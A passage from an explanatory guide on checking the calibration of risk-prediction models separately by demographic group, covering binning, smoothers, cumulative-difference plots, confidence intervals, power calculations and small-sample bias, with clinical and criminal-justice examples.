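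This is weaker evidence than it seems, because Harris and colleagues calculated these ratios on the same patients to whom they had fitted the model, and the model includes sex and Black race as predictors. Ordinary logistic regression sets its coefficients so that, for any group g with its own yes-or-no predictor,

Σ (i in g) y_i = Σ (i in g) p_i,

where y_i is 1 if person i had the event and 0 if not, and p_i is that person's predicted probability. In words, the predictions for the group add up to its number of events. The ratio for women and the ratio for Black patients therefore had to be 1. The same equation holds for the whole sample, so the ratio also had to be 1 for men and for all patients who are not Black, most of whom are White. (Harris and colleagues give an overall ratio of 0.985, which is hard to square with this equation or with the calibration intercept of 0 that they also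 report.)

The model separates patients who use only cocaine from the rest, but it has no predictor that separates the 1,075 people who use only methamphetamine from the 261 who use both drugs. For those who use both, the ratio was 1.21, so the model under-predicted their risk. Since the predictions for the two groups combined match their events, the model must slightly over-predict for those who use only methamphetamine. Their ratio would be about 0.95 if the mean predicted risk is about the same in both groups. The arithmetic is the same as for groups A and B, although with only 261 people the under-prediction could be due to chance.

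The regression does not guarantee that each group's curve has the right shape, but the model did well on this. The average distance between predicted and observed risk along the curve was 0.015 for Black patients and between 0.008 and 0.012 for the other three groups. These figures also come from the patients used to fit the model. Harris and colleagues say that the model needs testing on outside data before any clinic uses it. QMortality has a term for each ethnic group, yet errors for Chinese and Black African women appeared when it was tested in practices that had not contributed to it.

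### What the cases share and how the groupings differ

Models that passed the pooled check but failed by group usually gave predictions that were too high for some groups and too low for others. Several of these models already used the variable that defined the groups. Framingham includes age, QMortality includes ethnicity, and Laya has a setting for each type of question. A model therefore still needs to be checked by group on new data, even if its developer says it "accounts for" age or ethnicity.

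Checking calibration by age raises different problems from checking it by site. Almost every record includes age, and the age groups are large, but validators have to choose the cutoffs between bands. A single band from 40 to 74 would have hidden much of Framingham's error. With sites, the group that matters most is usually missing from the data, because the clinic that wants to adopt the model was not among those that tested it. The thrombosis study therefore needed a prediction interval as well as twelve separate results.

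Calibration is harder to check by ethnicity because some groups are small and records are incomplete. In the QMortality test, 22 percent of patients had no recorded ethnicity, and Hippisley-Cox and Coupland counted them with the White patients. Grouping by type of question is easier in one respect, since a developer can write more questions of a rare type but can't enlarge a small demographic group, such as Chinese women over 65. But there is no standard list of question types, so a validator has to guess which division will matter. The COMPAS curves for men and women diverged, even though sex seems the simplest grouping, with two large groups and few missing records.

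These cases do not show how common the problem is, partly because so few validators have checked for it. Riley and colleagues cite a review of 78 external validation studies published in 2010. Of these studies, 68 percent did not assess calibration even for the whole population, and only 11 included a calibration plot.

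## Building the plot step by step

A calibration plot by group requires only each person's score, outcome and group. Most of the work is in the choices made before drawing it. A careless choice can hide a gap between two groups or make one appear where none exists.

### 1. Find data the model has not seen

The validator needs people whose records the developers did not use to fit the model. Some checks succeed automatically on the fitting data, as the observed-to-expected ratios of Harris and colleagues did. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado (2026), in *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores*, warn that calibration can also look too good if developers rescale a model's scores using the data that trained it. A developer who fits, rescales and checks a model therefore needs three separate sets of people, or a scheme that never scores people with a version of the model fitted on their own records.

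These people should also come from the place where the model will be used. *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems* (Barocas, Guo and colleagues, 2021) compares several sources of data for evaluations by group. Reusing an existing dataset is quick and cheap, but it may contain few members of the groups that matter and may not resemble the people the system will score. Records from the place of use reflect the right population unless it changes over time. However, they may lack group labels or include few members of a small group. A hospital, for example, would score its own past patients and look up what happened to them.

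If group B is small, the validator can include more of its members. This leaves B's curve intact as long as, among people with the same score, selection does not depend on the outcome. It does shift the pooled curve, because it changes the mix of people. The validator corrects for this by weighting each person by the inverse of their chance of selection.

### 2. Fix the outcome and the follow-up window

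The outcome should be the event the score predicts, measured over the same period. Three years of records can't show whether a predicted ten-year risk is accurate. Whether the records capture the event equally well in every group is a separate problem.

Some people leave before the period ends, and the validator has to decide how to count them. Suppose 100 patients have the same ten-year risk score. Six have the event in the first five years, and 20 of the other 94 then move away. Of the 74 who remain, five have the event in the second five years. Counting those who moved as event-free gives an outcome rate of 11 percent, which is too low if any of them later had the event. Leaving them out gives 11 out of 80, or 13.8 percent, which is too high because it ignores their five event-free years. The Kaplan–Meier method multiplies the shares who get through each period without the event, 94/100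 and 69/74. The product is 87.6 percent, so the outcome rate is 12.4 percent.

That method assumes that people who left had the same later risk as those who stayed. The validator needs a different method for people who die of something else, one that treats death as a competing event. This problem also arose in the PREVENT studies.

Counting people who move away as event-free affects the comparison between groups as well as the overall level. If members of B move away more often than members of A, it lowers B's curve more than A's and can hide under-prediction. The valProbSurvival function in the CalibrationCurves package on CRAN draws calibration curves from this kind of follow-up data for Cox regression, a common model of the time until an event.

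### 3. Choose the groups before looking

A validator who draws curves for 40 groupings and reports the most striking one will nearly always find an apparent problem. Barocas and colleagues distinguish confirmatory evaluations, which test hypotheses stated in advance, from exploratory ones, which can only suggest what to test next. In their view, most of the well-known evaluations by group were exploratory. To keep the two kinds of evaluation separate, the validator should write down the groups before calculating any outcome rate.

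The list should include some intersections, such as older women or Black men. Barocas and colleagues cite the Gender Shades study, in which three commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph made more errors on women with darker skin than on women overall or on people with darker skin overall. But combining two sexes, five ethnic groups and four age bands makes 40 groups, many of them tiny. Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026) tried out *KAISEN*, a procedure for auditing clinical risk models, on synthetic patients. They name only three intersections in advance, alongside 15 single characteristics. They also point out that a clean result may just mean that the group was too small for the test to detect anything. Merging small groups makes the curves steadier but can hide differences between those groups.

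People with no recorded group should get their own curve. Counting them as White, as in the QMortality test, mixes any error specific to them into the White results.

Some validators infer missing group labels from names, addresses or photographs. Wrong labels usually make a gap between groups look smaller. Suppose that, among people with a score of 0.10, the true outcome rates are 0.19 for group B and 0.09 for group A. If 20 percent of the people labelled B really belong to A, 2 percent of those labelled A belong to B, and the mistakes are unrelated to the outcome, the measured rates are 0.17 for B and 0.092 for A. The true gap of 0.10 then appears as 0.078. Barocas and colleagues also object on ethical grounds that inference imposes a label on people who may not accept it. Where possible, asking people directly avoids both problems.

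### 4. Choose the bins

If the score takes only a few values, like the ten ranks of COMPAS or the three scores of groups A and B, each value can be its own bin. Everyone in a bin then has the same score, which avoids the difficulties described below. Some models come with official categories such as low, medium and high. Using these categories as bins shows the outcome rates for the groupings that doctors or judges act on, but they often cover a wide range of scores.

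For a continuous score, the usual options are bins of equal width and bins of equal count. Equal-width bins (0 to 0.1, 0.1 to 0.2) cover the scale evenly and are easy to read, but if the event is rare, nearly everyone falls into the first one or two and the rest are almost empty. Equal-count bins each hold enough people for a usable estimate, but the top one may stretch from 0.3 to 0.9 and average over the scores used to make treatment decisions.

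Equal-width and equal-count bins can lead to opposite conclusions about the same model. Xenopoulos, Rulff and colleagues (2022), in *Calibrate*, plotted a classifier that looked well calibrated with equal-count bins but miscalibrated between 0.5 and 0.9 with equal-width bins. Arrieta-Ibarra, Gujral and colleagues (2022), in *Metrics of calibration for probabilistic predictions*, warn that the freedom to choose bins lets an analyst "fudge results", on purpose or by accident. The validator should therefore fix the bins before seeing the outcomes. Roy and colleagues also calculate each group's expected calibration error (ECE) with both kinds of bin, to see whether the results agree.

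More bins show more detail but also add noise. Using ten is mostly a habit, which Xenopoulos and colleagues trace to a table of rain forecasts from 1920. *Cumulative deviation of a subpopulation from the full population* (Tygert, 2020) simulates a population of 50,000 with a group of 5,000 whose outcome rate has a narrow notch at scores around 0.25. Ten bins blurred the notch. Fifty equal-count bins revealed it, but the rates varied so much at random from bin to bin that real variation was hard to separate from noise. One cut point should be at the decision threshold, so that no bin mixes people above it with people below it.

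Every group should have the same bins. If each group is divided into its own tenths, the top tenth might start at 0.3 in one group and 0.6 in another, so comparing the groups' last points would mean comparing people with different scores. Separate bins do make each group's points about equally precise. A validator can keep most of that advantage by taking the cut points from the smallest group's scores and applying them to everyone, though bins will be wide wherever that group has few members.

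Lane recommends placing each point at the mean score of the people in its bin, rather than at the middle of the bin as many plots do, because scores are rarely spread evenly across a bin. In a plot by group, using the midpoint can show a gap between groups where none exists.

Take two new groups, C and D, and a model that is perfectly calibrated for both. In the bin from 0.20 to 0.40, everyone has a score of either 0.22 or 0.38:

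| Group | People at 0.22 | People at 0.38 | Mean score | Outcome rate | Apparent error at the midpoint, 0.30 | Error at the mean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 800 | 200 | 0.252 | 0.252 | −0.048 | 0 |
| D | 200 | 800 | 0.348 | 0.348 | +0.048 | 0 |

Groups C and D have identical curves, but D's members have higher scores within the bin. Plotting both points at 0.30 therefore makes the model seem to over-predict for C and under-predict for D, with an outcome gap of almost 0.10. If each point is plotted at its group's own mean score, both lie on the diagonal. Splitting the bin at 0.30 also removes the false gap.

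Using the mean score fully solves the problem only if the shared curve is straight within the bin. Suppose the outcome rate in both groups is 0.10 at a score of 0.20, 0.12 at 0.30 and 0.30 at 0.40. If all of C's members score 0.30, while half of D's score 0.20 and half score 0.40, both groups have a mean score of 0.30, but the outcome rate is 0.12 in C and 0.20 in D. Only narrower bins or a smooth curve help here.

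Wide bins distort real gaps too. If a single bin held the scores 0.10 and 0.20 from the example of groups A and B, the outcome rate would be 0.115 in A and 0.255 in B, a difference of 0.140. But the gap between the groups at the same score, averaged over B's members in that bin, is only 0.125. The other 0.015 arises because B's members in the bin have a higher mean score than A's, 0.150 against 0.131.

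### 5. Or fit a smooth curve

A smoother replaces the bins with a continuous line. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, a set of recommendations from 2024, gives two reasons to use one: the look of a binned plot depends on the cut points, and people with very different predicted risks can share a bin. The paper includes an example plot with both binned points and a smooth line, so readers can see whether the line follows the data.

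The simplest smoother is logistic recalibration, the model behind the calibration slope, fitted separately in each group:

logit P(Y=1 | S=s, G=g) = α_g + ζ_g · logit(s).

For the 10,000 people in groups A and B, this gives α = −0.30 and ζ = 0.92 for A, and α = 0.51 and ζ = 0.90 for B. The slopes are nearly equal, so the two curves differ mainly in level. The method works in fairly small groups because it estimates only two numbers. However, the fitted curve is a straight line on the log-odds scale and can cross the diagonal only once, so it can't show that a model is right for low and high scores but too low in between.

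*Translation of Black-Box Clinical Prediction Models into Standalone Transparent Nomograms* (2026), a study of risk models for heart transplantation, uses this approach to look for differences by sex and race. It adds a term for the group to the intercept and slope models and tests whether the fit improves. Only three of the 112 results had a p-value below 0.05, and chance alone would produce five or six. One of the three was for a model with a slope of 0.40 for Black recipients and 0.83 for White recipients. If real, this difference would mean the model's predictions were far too extreme for Black recipients.

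Loess is more flexible. At each score, it fits a small regression to the people with nearby scores, giving the most weight to the nearest. The span, which is the share of the data used in each regression, matters as much as bin width does in a binned plot. A short span gives a jagged curve, and a long one flattens real bends. Loess is least reliable at the ends. Sadatsafavi, Rezaeianzadeh and Sadatsafavi (2026), in *Simple, general strategies for correcting the upward bias of calibration summaries*, note that the usual smoothers are roughly unbiased except close to the lowest and highest predicted risks. Bias at the high end matters because in many clinics the highest risks lead to treatment.

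Restricted cubic splines join several curved pieces at fixed scores, called knots, and continue as straight lines beyond the outermost knots. They are steadier than loess, but their shape depends on the number and position of the knots, and the straight ends can make the curve look well supported at scores where a group has almost no members.

Splines fitted separately to small groups can be badly inaccurate. *Clustered Flexible Calibration Plots For Binary Outcomes Using Random Effects Modeling* (2025) compares ways to draw a curve for each medical centre. Curves from splines fitted centre by centre were further from the true curves than those from a single mixed model, which pulls each centre's curve towards the average. This pull, known as shrinkage, is useful when there are many small centres, but less suitable for comparing two ethnic groups, because it narrows the gap the comparison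 is meant to measure. The guide to CalibrationCurves also warns that its methods for clustered data tend to underestimate differences between clusters.

Isotonic regression finds the best-fitting curve that never falls as the score rises. Wherever the observed rates fall, it merges neighbouring scores into a flat step. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado recommend it as a stable alternative to bins because there is no bin width to choose. However, it can't show a downward slope. In the earlier example of Simpson's paradox, the high-risk group's outcome rate fell from 0.90 to 0.85 as the score rose. Isotonic regression would draw a flat line between the two rates and hide the drop. In small groups, it also tends to produce a few large steps that look like real jumps.

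The validator should use the same smoother with the same settings in every group. Software that sets the span or knots automatically may draw a straighter curve for one group only because that group has less data.

### 6. Add intervals, counts and a histogram

Each point or curve needs an interval that shows its uncertainty, and each point needs the number of people and events it is based on. Without them, a point based on 12 people looks as reliable as one based on 12,000.

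A histogram of scores for each group belongs under the plot. Xenopoulos and colleagues point out that two models can have identical-looking calibration plots but very different average errors, because the people are concentrated in different bins. The histograms also show where the groups can be compared. If no one in group B scores above 0.6, B's curve should stop there, even if the software extends it to 1.

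Summary numbers need particular care in small groups. The integrated calibration index (ICI) is the average absolute distance between a smooth calibration curve and the diagonal, a counterpart of the ECE that needs no bins. Sadatsafavi and colleagues show that it is biased upward. A random error above the diagonal and one below it would cancel in a plain average, but taking absolute values makes both positive. In one of their examples the true error at a point is 0.010, and the average estimate of its absolute size is 0.025. If a model is perfectly calibrated and the estimate at a point has a normal distribution with standard error σ, the expected absolute error there is

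σ · √(2/π) ≈ 0.80 σ.

Even if the model is perfectly calibrated for both groups, a large group with a standard error of 0.01 along the curve will therefore have an ICI of about 0.008, and a small group with a standard error of 0.04 will have an ICI of about 0.032.

*Point Estimate Evaluation*, part of the guide to the Python fairness package EquiBoots, includes an example that fits this pattern. For a model that predicts income, it gives each racial group's calibration error, based on the area between the group's curve and the diagonal. The error is 0.040 for 8,218 White people, 0.054 for 883 Black people and 0.140 for 253 Asian or Pacific Islander people. For the two smallest groups, with 99 and 72 people, it is 0.323 and 0.277. The model may really be worse for small groups, but the bias would also produce larger errors in smaller groups.

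Sadatsafavi and colleagues offer corrections that need only the curve and its standard errors. Global Inversion removed the most bias in their tests. It shrinks the whole error curve by a single factor, chosen so that the shrunken errors plus random noise would on average give the observed ICI. It can slightly increase the typical error of the estimate when there is little bias to remove.

### 7. Draw the pooled curve beside the group curves

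The pooled curve shows the result of the usual check, so a reader can see whether that check would have missed the problem. It should not replace the comparison between groups, because it usually lies close to the largest group's curve even when it does not lie close to a small group's.

The pooled curve also helps to catch programming mistakes. If the pooled rate in a bin is not the weighted average of the group rates, someone is missing or counted twice. The whole procedure with bins is short:

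```
input: score s, outcome y and group g for each person (new data)
cuts = the score's own values, or cut points shared by all groups

for each group, and for everyone together:
    for each bin between two cuts:
        n = number of members in the bin
        if n = 0: skip the bin
        x = mean score of these members
        r = share of these members with the event
        plot the point (x, r) with its interval; save n, x and r
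    draw a histogram of the members' scores below the plot

if s is a probability: draw the diagonal
check each bin: sum over groups of (n_group / n_all) * r_group = r_all
```

The last line applies only when each person belongs to exactly one group. Overlapping groups, such as women and women over 65, need a separate check.

### 8. Consider a plot of cumulative differences

Bins and smoothers both force the validator to decide how much detail to give up. A plot of cumulative differences avoids that decision. To draw one for a single group, sort its n members from the lowest score to the highest. Then go through them in order and keep a running total of outcome minus score, divided by n:

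C_k = (1/n) · Σ (j = 1 to k) (y_j − s_j),

where y_j is 1 if the person in position j had the event and 0 if not, and s_j is that person's score. The horizontal axis shows k/n, the share of the group counted so far, and the vertical axis shows C_k.

The slope of the line over any stretch is the model's average error for the people in that stretch. A rising line means the model under-predicts, a falling line means it over-predicts, and a flat line means it is calibrated there. The height at one point matters little, because an error at low scores shifts everything to its right up or down without changing the later slopes.

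In group B, the first 40 percent of members have a score of 0.10 and an error of +0.09, so the line climbs to about 0.036. The next 40 percent have a score of 0.20 and an error of +0.12, which raises the line to 0.084. The last 20 percent have a score of 0.40 and an error of +0.14, so the line rises most steeply here and ends at 0.112. Group A's line falls slowly to −0.020. The line for the whole population stays flat apart from random movement.

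This version needs scores that are probabilities. For rank scores, or to compare a group with the full population, Tygert's 2020 paper replaces the score in the formula with the average outcome of people in that population with nearly the same score. The slope is then the group's outcome rate minus the population's. In the simulation with the notch near 0.25, this plot showed the notch clearly and with little noise.

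Tygert (2021), *A graphical method of cumulative differences between two subpopulations*, adapts the plot to compare two groups with each other. The method sorts the members of both groups into one list by score and divides it into blocks of neighbouring people from the same group, so that the blocks alternate between groups. It compares the average outcome in each block with the mean of the averages in the two adjacent blocks, always subtracting the same group from the other, and adds up the differences. The slope of the resulting plot is the gap between the groups' outcome rates. In one simulation, with 10,000 people in one group and 7,000 in the other, the two groups' outcome rates swapped places over a short range of scores near 0.9. The cumulative plot showed the swap clearly. Ten bins smoothed it away, and 50 bins still blurred it and made the points at low scores noisy.

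Tygert chose these examples to demonstrate the method, but in another of them the oscillations at low scores were hard to see even on the cumulative plot. When the two groups had identical curves, the line drifted like a random walk, and a reader could easily mistake the drift for real gaps. Tygert therefore draws a triangle at the left edge to show how far the line might drift by chance.

Each plot can be summarized by the Kuiper statistic, which is the distance between the line's highest and lowest points, counting the start at zero. *Measuring multi-calibration* (2025) uses it instead of the ECE and ICI because of a proof by Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues. They show that if a validator keeps narrowing the bins as the sample grows, so that the number of people in each stays limited, a perfectly calibrated model's binned error never falls to zero, while its Kuiper statistic does. The proof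 matters less to a validator who uses ten bins with many people in each.

The main drawback of cumulative plots is that few readers know them. A doctor can read from an ordinary group curve that 19 percent of people in group B with a score of 0.10 have the event, but can't read that from a cumulative line. The method also assumes that no two people have the same score, so tied scores have to be put in random order or changed by tiny random amounts. Tygert recommends comparing a group with the full population where possible, and comparing two groups directly only when necessary. For most reports, the binned or smoothed plot should come first, followed by the cumulative plot to check for anything the bins hid.

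### Software that draws curves by group

In R, the valProbCluster function in the CalibrationCurves package draws one curve per cluster if the user sets cluster_curves to TRUE. It is designed for hospitals, and by default it applies shrinkage to these curves. To compare a few large groups, it is safer to run the package's basic function, val.prob.ci.2, once for each group. This function returns the coordinates of each curve and its interval, which the user can plot on shared axes.

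Meta's Python package MCGrad includes the function plot_calibration_curve_by_segment (*Source code for mcgrad.plotting*), which plots each group in a separate panel, without a pooled curve or a histogram. It offers equal-width or equal-count bins, places each point at the bin's mean score, adds intervals, and colours a point red if its interval misses the diagonal. It calculates the bins from each group's own scores, so the cut points may differ between groups, and it drops any bin with missing values without notice.

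The function eq_plot_group_curves in EquiBoots can draw all the groups' curves on one pair of axes. It has options for setting the number of bins, smoothing the curves and leaving out groups below a minimum size, but not for drawing intervals around the curves. Leaving out small groups makes the plot tidier, but the report should name them. Calibrate, a tool by Xenopoulos and colleagues, runs in a Jupyter notebook and redraws the curve when the user selects a range of some feature, such as age. This is convenient for exploring, but every new selection is another look at the data. For cumulative plots, Tygert provides two open Python packages: fbcdgraph, which compares a group with the full population, and fbcddisgraph, which compares two groups.

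### What to report

Another validator should be able to redraw the plot from the report. A clinic with a different mix of patients can also use the shares in the pooled row below to work out what its own pooled curve would look like.

| Item | What to report |
|---|---|
| Data | Where and when the people received their scores; whether any of them were in the data used to fit or rescale the model; any sampling weights |
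| Outcome | Definition and follow-up window; number in each group who left early, and how the analysis treats them |
| Groups | The list, and whether it dates from before the analysis; source of the labels; share missing or inferred |
| Bins | Cut points and the rule behind them; whether a second rule changes the result |
| Smoother | Type, with its span or knots; whether it uses shrinkage |
| Each point | Number of people and events, mean score, outcome rate and interval |
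| Each group | Size, base rate and score histogram; calibration intercept and slope; ECE or ICI, with any correction for bias |
| Pooled curve | Outcome rate in each bin, and each group's share of the people in it |
| Software | Package, version and any settings that differ from the defaults |

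## Telling a real gap from noise

Even if two groups have identical true curves, their curves on the plot will differ, because each point is the outcome rate among a limited number of people. Suppose a model is perfectly calibrated and 50 people have a score of 0.20. On average, ten of them will have the outcome, but the observed rate can easily be anywhere from 0.09 to 0.31. If two groups each have 50 people at that score, a gap of 0.16 or more between their outcome rates will appear by chance in about one sample in 20.

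By chance, the observed outcome rate typically differs from the true rate by about one standard error, √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the true rate and n is the number of people. Halving the standard error takes four times as many people.

### An interval for each point

The textbook 95 percent interval for an outcome rate is the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. It breaks down in small bins. If none of 20 people have the event, it runs from 0 to 0, as if the true rate were known exactly. The Wilson interval avoids this. For an observed rate r among n people, its two ends are

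( r + z²/2n ± z · √( r(1 − r)/n + z²/4n² ) ) / ( 1 + z²/n ),

with z = 1.96 for 95 percent. For no events among 20 people it runs from 0 to 0.16. The interval contains the true rates that a test at the 5 percent level would not reject, so checking whether it includes the score is a test of calibration at that score.

In the running example, group B's true outcome rate at a score of 0.20 is 0.32. If 16 of 50 people have the event, the interval runs from 0.21 to 0.46. It excludes 0.20, so chance is unlikely to explain the under-prediction. If 8 of 25 people have the event, the observed rate is still 0.32, but the interval runs from 0.17 to 0.52. These data are consistent with a calibrated model, but also with one that predicts less than half of B's true risk.

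### How many people a comparison needs

The power of a test is its chance of detecting a gap that really exists. For 80 percent power at the 5 percent level, each group needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [ p_A(1 − p_A) + p_B(1 − p_B) ] / (p_A − p_B)²

people at the score in question. To tell an outcome rate of 17 percent from one of 32 percent, that is about 125 people per group. To tell 17 percent from 22 percent, it is about 980.

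These counts include only people in one group with one particular score, so the whole sample has to be much larger. In the example population, only 6 percent of people are members of B with a score of 0.20. A sample needs about 2,100 people to include 125 of them, and about 16,000 to include 980.

Adding more members of the larger group helps only a little. Even with unlimited data on A, a validator would need 76 members of B at that score to detect the larger gap and about 540 to detect the smaller one.

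### Why overlapping intervals do not show that two groups are equal

Readers often compare two groups by checking whether their intervals overlap, and this misses real gaps. Suppose that at a score of 0.20, 17 of 100 people in A and 32 of 100 in B have the event. The Wilson intervals are 0.11 to 0.26 and 0.24 to 0.42, which overlap. But the question is about the difference, which needs its own interval:

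(r_B − r_A) ± 1.96 · √( r_A(1 − r_A)/n_A + r_B(1 − r_B)/n_B ).

The 95 percent confidence interval for the gap runs from 0.03 to 0.27, so it excludes zero. The usual two-proportion test gives a p-value of 0.014, meaning that if the true rates were equal, a gap at least this large would appear in 1.4 percent of samples.

Checking whether two 95% confidence intervals overlap can give a different result from testing the difference between the rates, because independent errors partly offset each other. If both rates have a standard error of σ, their difference has a standard error of 1.41σ, so a gap is significant at the 5% level once it exceeds 2.77σ. The intervals stop overlapping only when the gap exceeds 3.92σ, so a lack of overlap is good evidence of a gap, but the gap may be real even if they overlap.

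A validator can also report a gap between groups that the data do not support. Suppose 16 of 50 people in B and 12 of 50 in A have the event at a score of 0.20. B's interval excludes 0.20 and A's, from 0.14 to 0.37, includes it, so a validator might report that the model fails for B and works for A. But the groups' event rates differ by only 0.08, with a p-value of 0.37, so the data do not show that calibration differs between the groups.

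### One test for the whole curve

Testing each score separately wastes information, because a group whose outcome rate is too high at one score is often too high at the others. A logistic model can use all the scores together:

logit P(Y=1 | S=s, G) = α + ζ · logit(s) + β · B + γ · B · logit(s),

where B is 1 for members of group B and 0 for members of A. This is the recalibration model from the previous section, fitted to both groups at once.

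| Coefficient | What it measures | Value if the model is calibrated for both groups | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| α | Intercept of A's curve | 0 | −0.30 |
| ζ | Slope of A's curve | 1 | 0.92 |
| β | B's intercept minus A's (difference in level) | 0 | 0.81 |
| γ | B's slope minus A's | 0 | −0.02 |

To test whether the group curves are equal, the validator fits the model with and without β and γ, doubles the difference in log-likelihood, and compares the result with a chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom. This test doesn't check whether the shared curve lies on the diagonal. To check both at once, the validator does the same with the full model and one in which α, β and γ are fixed at 0 and ζ at 1, using four degrees of freedom.

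When γ is in the model, β is the gap at a score of 0.5, where logit(s) is zero. In a clinic where hardly anyone scores 0.5, that gap matters little. Subtracting logit(0.20) from every logit(s) makes β the gap at a score of 0.20. In the example, β then becomes 0.84, so at that score the odds of the event are 2.3 times as high in B as in A.

Using all the scores takes much less data than testing at a single score. In the example, if the slopes are equal and the validator tests only β, a sample of roughly 500 people, 75 of them in B, gives 80 percent power. A test at the score of 0.20 alone would need almost 1,500 people for the same power.

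Logistic recalibration fits a straight line, α + ζ · logit(s), so it can hide a gap that changes direction twice. For rank scores such as those of COMPAS, a separate intercept for each rank replaces that line. Validators who prefer cumulative plots can use the p-values in *Calibration of P-values for calibration and for deviation of a subpopulation* (2022), which test whether a group departs from the full population at equal scores and need neither bins nor a straight line.

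### Jewish and Arab stroke patients at one hospital

In *Same Hospital, Different Outcome*, Ryder, Badarny and colleagues (2026) studied 499 people with acute ischemic stroke at a medical center in northern Israel. They modeled the risk of dying in hospital for 487 of these patients using age, sex, stroke severity and C-reactive protein (a blood marker of inflammation), but not population group. They then checked the model's calibration separately for Jewish and Arab patients.

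| | Predicted deaths | Actual deaths | Observed-to-expected ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jewish patients | 25.4 | 31 | 1.22 | 0.86 to 1.73 |
| Arab patients | 15.6 | 10 | 0.64 | 0.35 to 1.19 |

When Ryder and colleagues added a group term to the recalibration model, with the same slope for everyone, the difference in level was 0.73 on the log-odds scale (p = 0.048), so at the same predicted risk, the odds of death were about twice as high for Jewish patients. A validator who looked only at the two groups' intervals would have missed this difference, because both intervals include 1 and they overlap.

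The evidence for this gap is weak. Its interval runs from 0.01 to 1.53, so the odds could be almost equal or more than four times as high. With only ten deaths among the Arab patients, one more would probably have raised the p-value above 0.05. A test of whether the slopes differed gave a p-value of 0.751. If that test started from the model with the group term, as is usual, the two results together imply a p-value of about 0.14 for the joint test of level and slope.

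That the two errors run in opposite directions isn't extra evidence of a real gap. A logistic regression's predictions add up to the actual number of deaths in the data used to fit it, here 41, so any overestimate must be offset by an underestimate elsewhere. Ryder and colleagues call the comparison exploratory and want it tested in other hospitals.

Their study also illustrates why finding a significant effect in one group but not the other does not show that the effect differs between them. Older age raised the risk of death significantly among Jewish patients (p = 0.003) but not among Arab patients (p = 0.466). The direct test of whether the effect of age differed between the groups was not significant (p = 0.204).

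### Many cells, many false alarms

A plot with five groups and ten bins has 50 points. If a validator tests each at the 5 percent level, an average of two or three will look miscalibrated even if the model is perfectly calibrated for every group. If the points are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 92 percent.

The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5 percent cut-off by the number of tests, so each of the 50 points needs a p-value below 0.001. This keeps the chance of any false alarm below 5 percent but makes real gaps harder to find. At that cut-off, detecting a gap between rates of 17 and 32 percent takes about 270 people per group at the score, up from 125.

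The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 0.001, the second with 0.002, and so on up to 0.05 for the fiftieth. It then flags the last p-value below its limit and all those before it. This limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged points to 5 percent. Ryder and colleagues used it when they tested whether 13 further variables were linked to death differently in the two groups. The smallest p-value, for white blood cell count, was 0.003 before adjustment and 0.037 after.

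A better plan is to run fewer tests. The validator can run one joint test for each grouping named in advance, and look at individual bins only to see where a gap lies. Searches over many groups not named in advance need stronger safeguards.

Judging points one at a time can also miss a clear pattern. All ten of a group's points may lie slightly above the diagonal, each with an interval that includes the diagonal. If each point were equally likely to fall on either side, all ten would land on the same side in only about 1 in 500 samples.

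### Records that are not independent

All these formulas assume that each record is a separate piece of evidence. Ten visits by one patient, or 200 patients of one doctor, contain less information than the same number of unrelated records. If each cluster has m records and the correlation between outcomes within a cluster is ρ, n records are worth only about

n / ( 1 + (m − 1) · ρ )

independent ones. Suppose the 50 records from group B come from ten patients with five visits each, and ρ is 0.3. They are then worth about 23 independent records. The interval for 16 events widens to about 0.17 to 0.53 and no longer excludes 0.20.

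Software that ignores clusters of records from the same patient or hospital produces confidence intervals that are too narrow. One solution is a bootstrap that resamples patients or hospitals, with all their records, and recalculates the gap each time. This method needs a fair number of clusters; ten patients are too few.

### Why small groups seem worse calibrated

Noise inflates expected calibration error (ECE) and the integrated calibration index (ICI), and the effect can be large in small groups. Sadatsafavi and colleagues measured it using data from GUSTO-I, a trial in heart-attack patients. They fitted a model of 30-day mortality to 8,830 patients and calculated its ICI on random samples of the other 32,000. The same model's ICI averaged 0.0130 in samples of 500 and 0.0044 on all 32,000. A perfectly calibrated model would have scored 0.0120 in the small samples. Their Global Inversion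 correction lowered the two averages to 0.0067 and 0.0039, removing most of the bias but not all.

An ordinary bootstrap interval doesn't solve this, because every resample gives a positive ICI. So the interval excludes zero even when the model is perfectly calibrated.

Bias from small samples can look like unfairness. Ricci Lara, Mosquera and colleagues (2023), in *Towards unraveling calibration biases in medical image analysis*, trained a neural network to recognise malignant skin lesions in a Brazilian dataset with about 20 times as many cases on light skin as on dark skin. Several calibration measures were significantly worse for dark skin. When they randomly reduced the light-skin group to the size of the dark-skin group, the differences disappeared.

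A smaller sample also makes real differences harder to detect, so this alone does not prove that the original differences were false. Ricci Lara and colleagues therefore simulated a million cases with known probabilities. Even with perfectly calibrated scores, the ECE was significantly higher on a tenth of the test data than on all of it. The effect faded as they made the calibration worse. *The Confidence Trap* (2026), a study of gender bias in language models, likewise found a large ECE that depended only modestly on sample size, averaging 0.263 on samples of 50 sentences and 0.240 on samples of 500.

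A validator can compare ECEs with a permutation test, which shuffles the group labels among people with the same score, recalculates the difference in ECE, and repeats this a thousand times. The small group stays small in every shuffle, so the shuffled differences contain the same bias. The outcome gap is still better to test, because ECE doesn't show the direction of the error.

The number of bins matters too. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) found that the number of bins that gives the least biased estimate depends on the sample size. In KAISEN, the audit procedure for clinical risk models, Roy and colleagues calculated the ECE of 1,248 combinations of disease and patient group. The average ECE was 0.069 with equal-width bins and 0.076 with equal-count bins, and the two methods ranked the combinations almost identically, with a correlation of 0.96.

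The researchers conclude that their results do not depend on the choice of bins. But both calculations use the same patients, so they share the same noise. The median group had 308 patients, or about 31 per bin, and with so few, even a perfectly calibrated model would have an ECE of roughly 0.05. The error in the worst bin averaged 0.341, about five times the ECE, and ranked the groupings differently. Noise affects this measure even more, because the worst bin is often the one where chance added the most error.

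### Gaps that came from tied scores

Some false gaps come from the software. *The Calibrated Deepfake Trust Score (CDTS)* (Biswas, 2026) audited programs that estimate the probability that a picture of a face is fake. A preliminary version had reported significant gaps in calibration by gender, age and skin appearance, but these came from the way the code handled tied scores.

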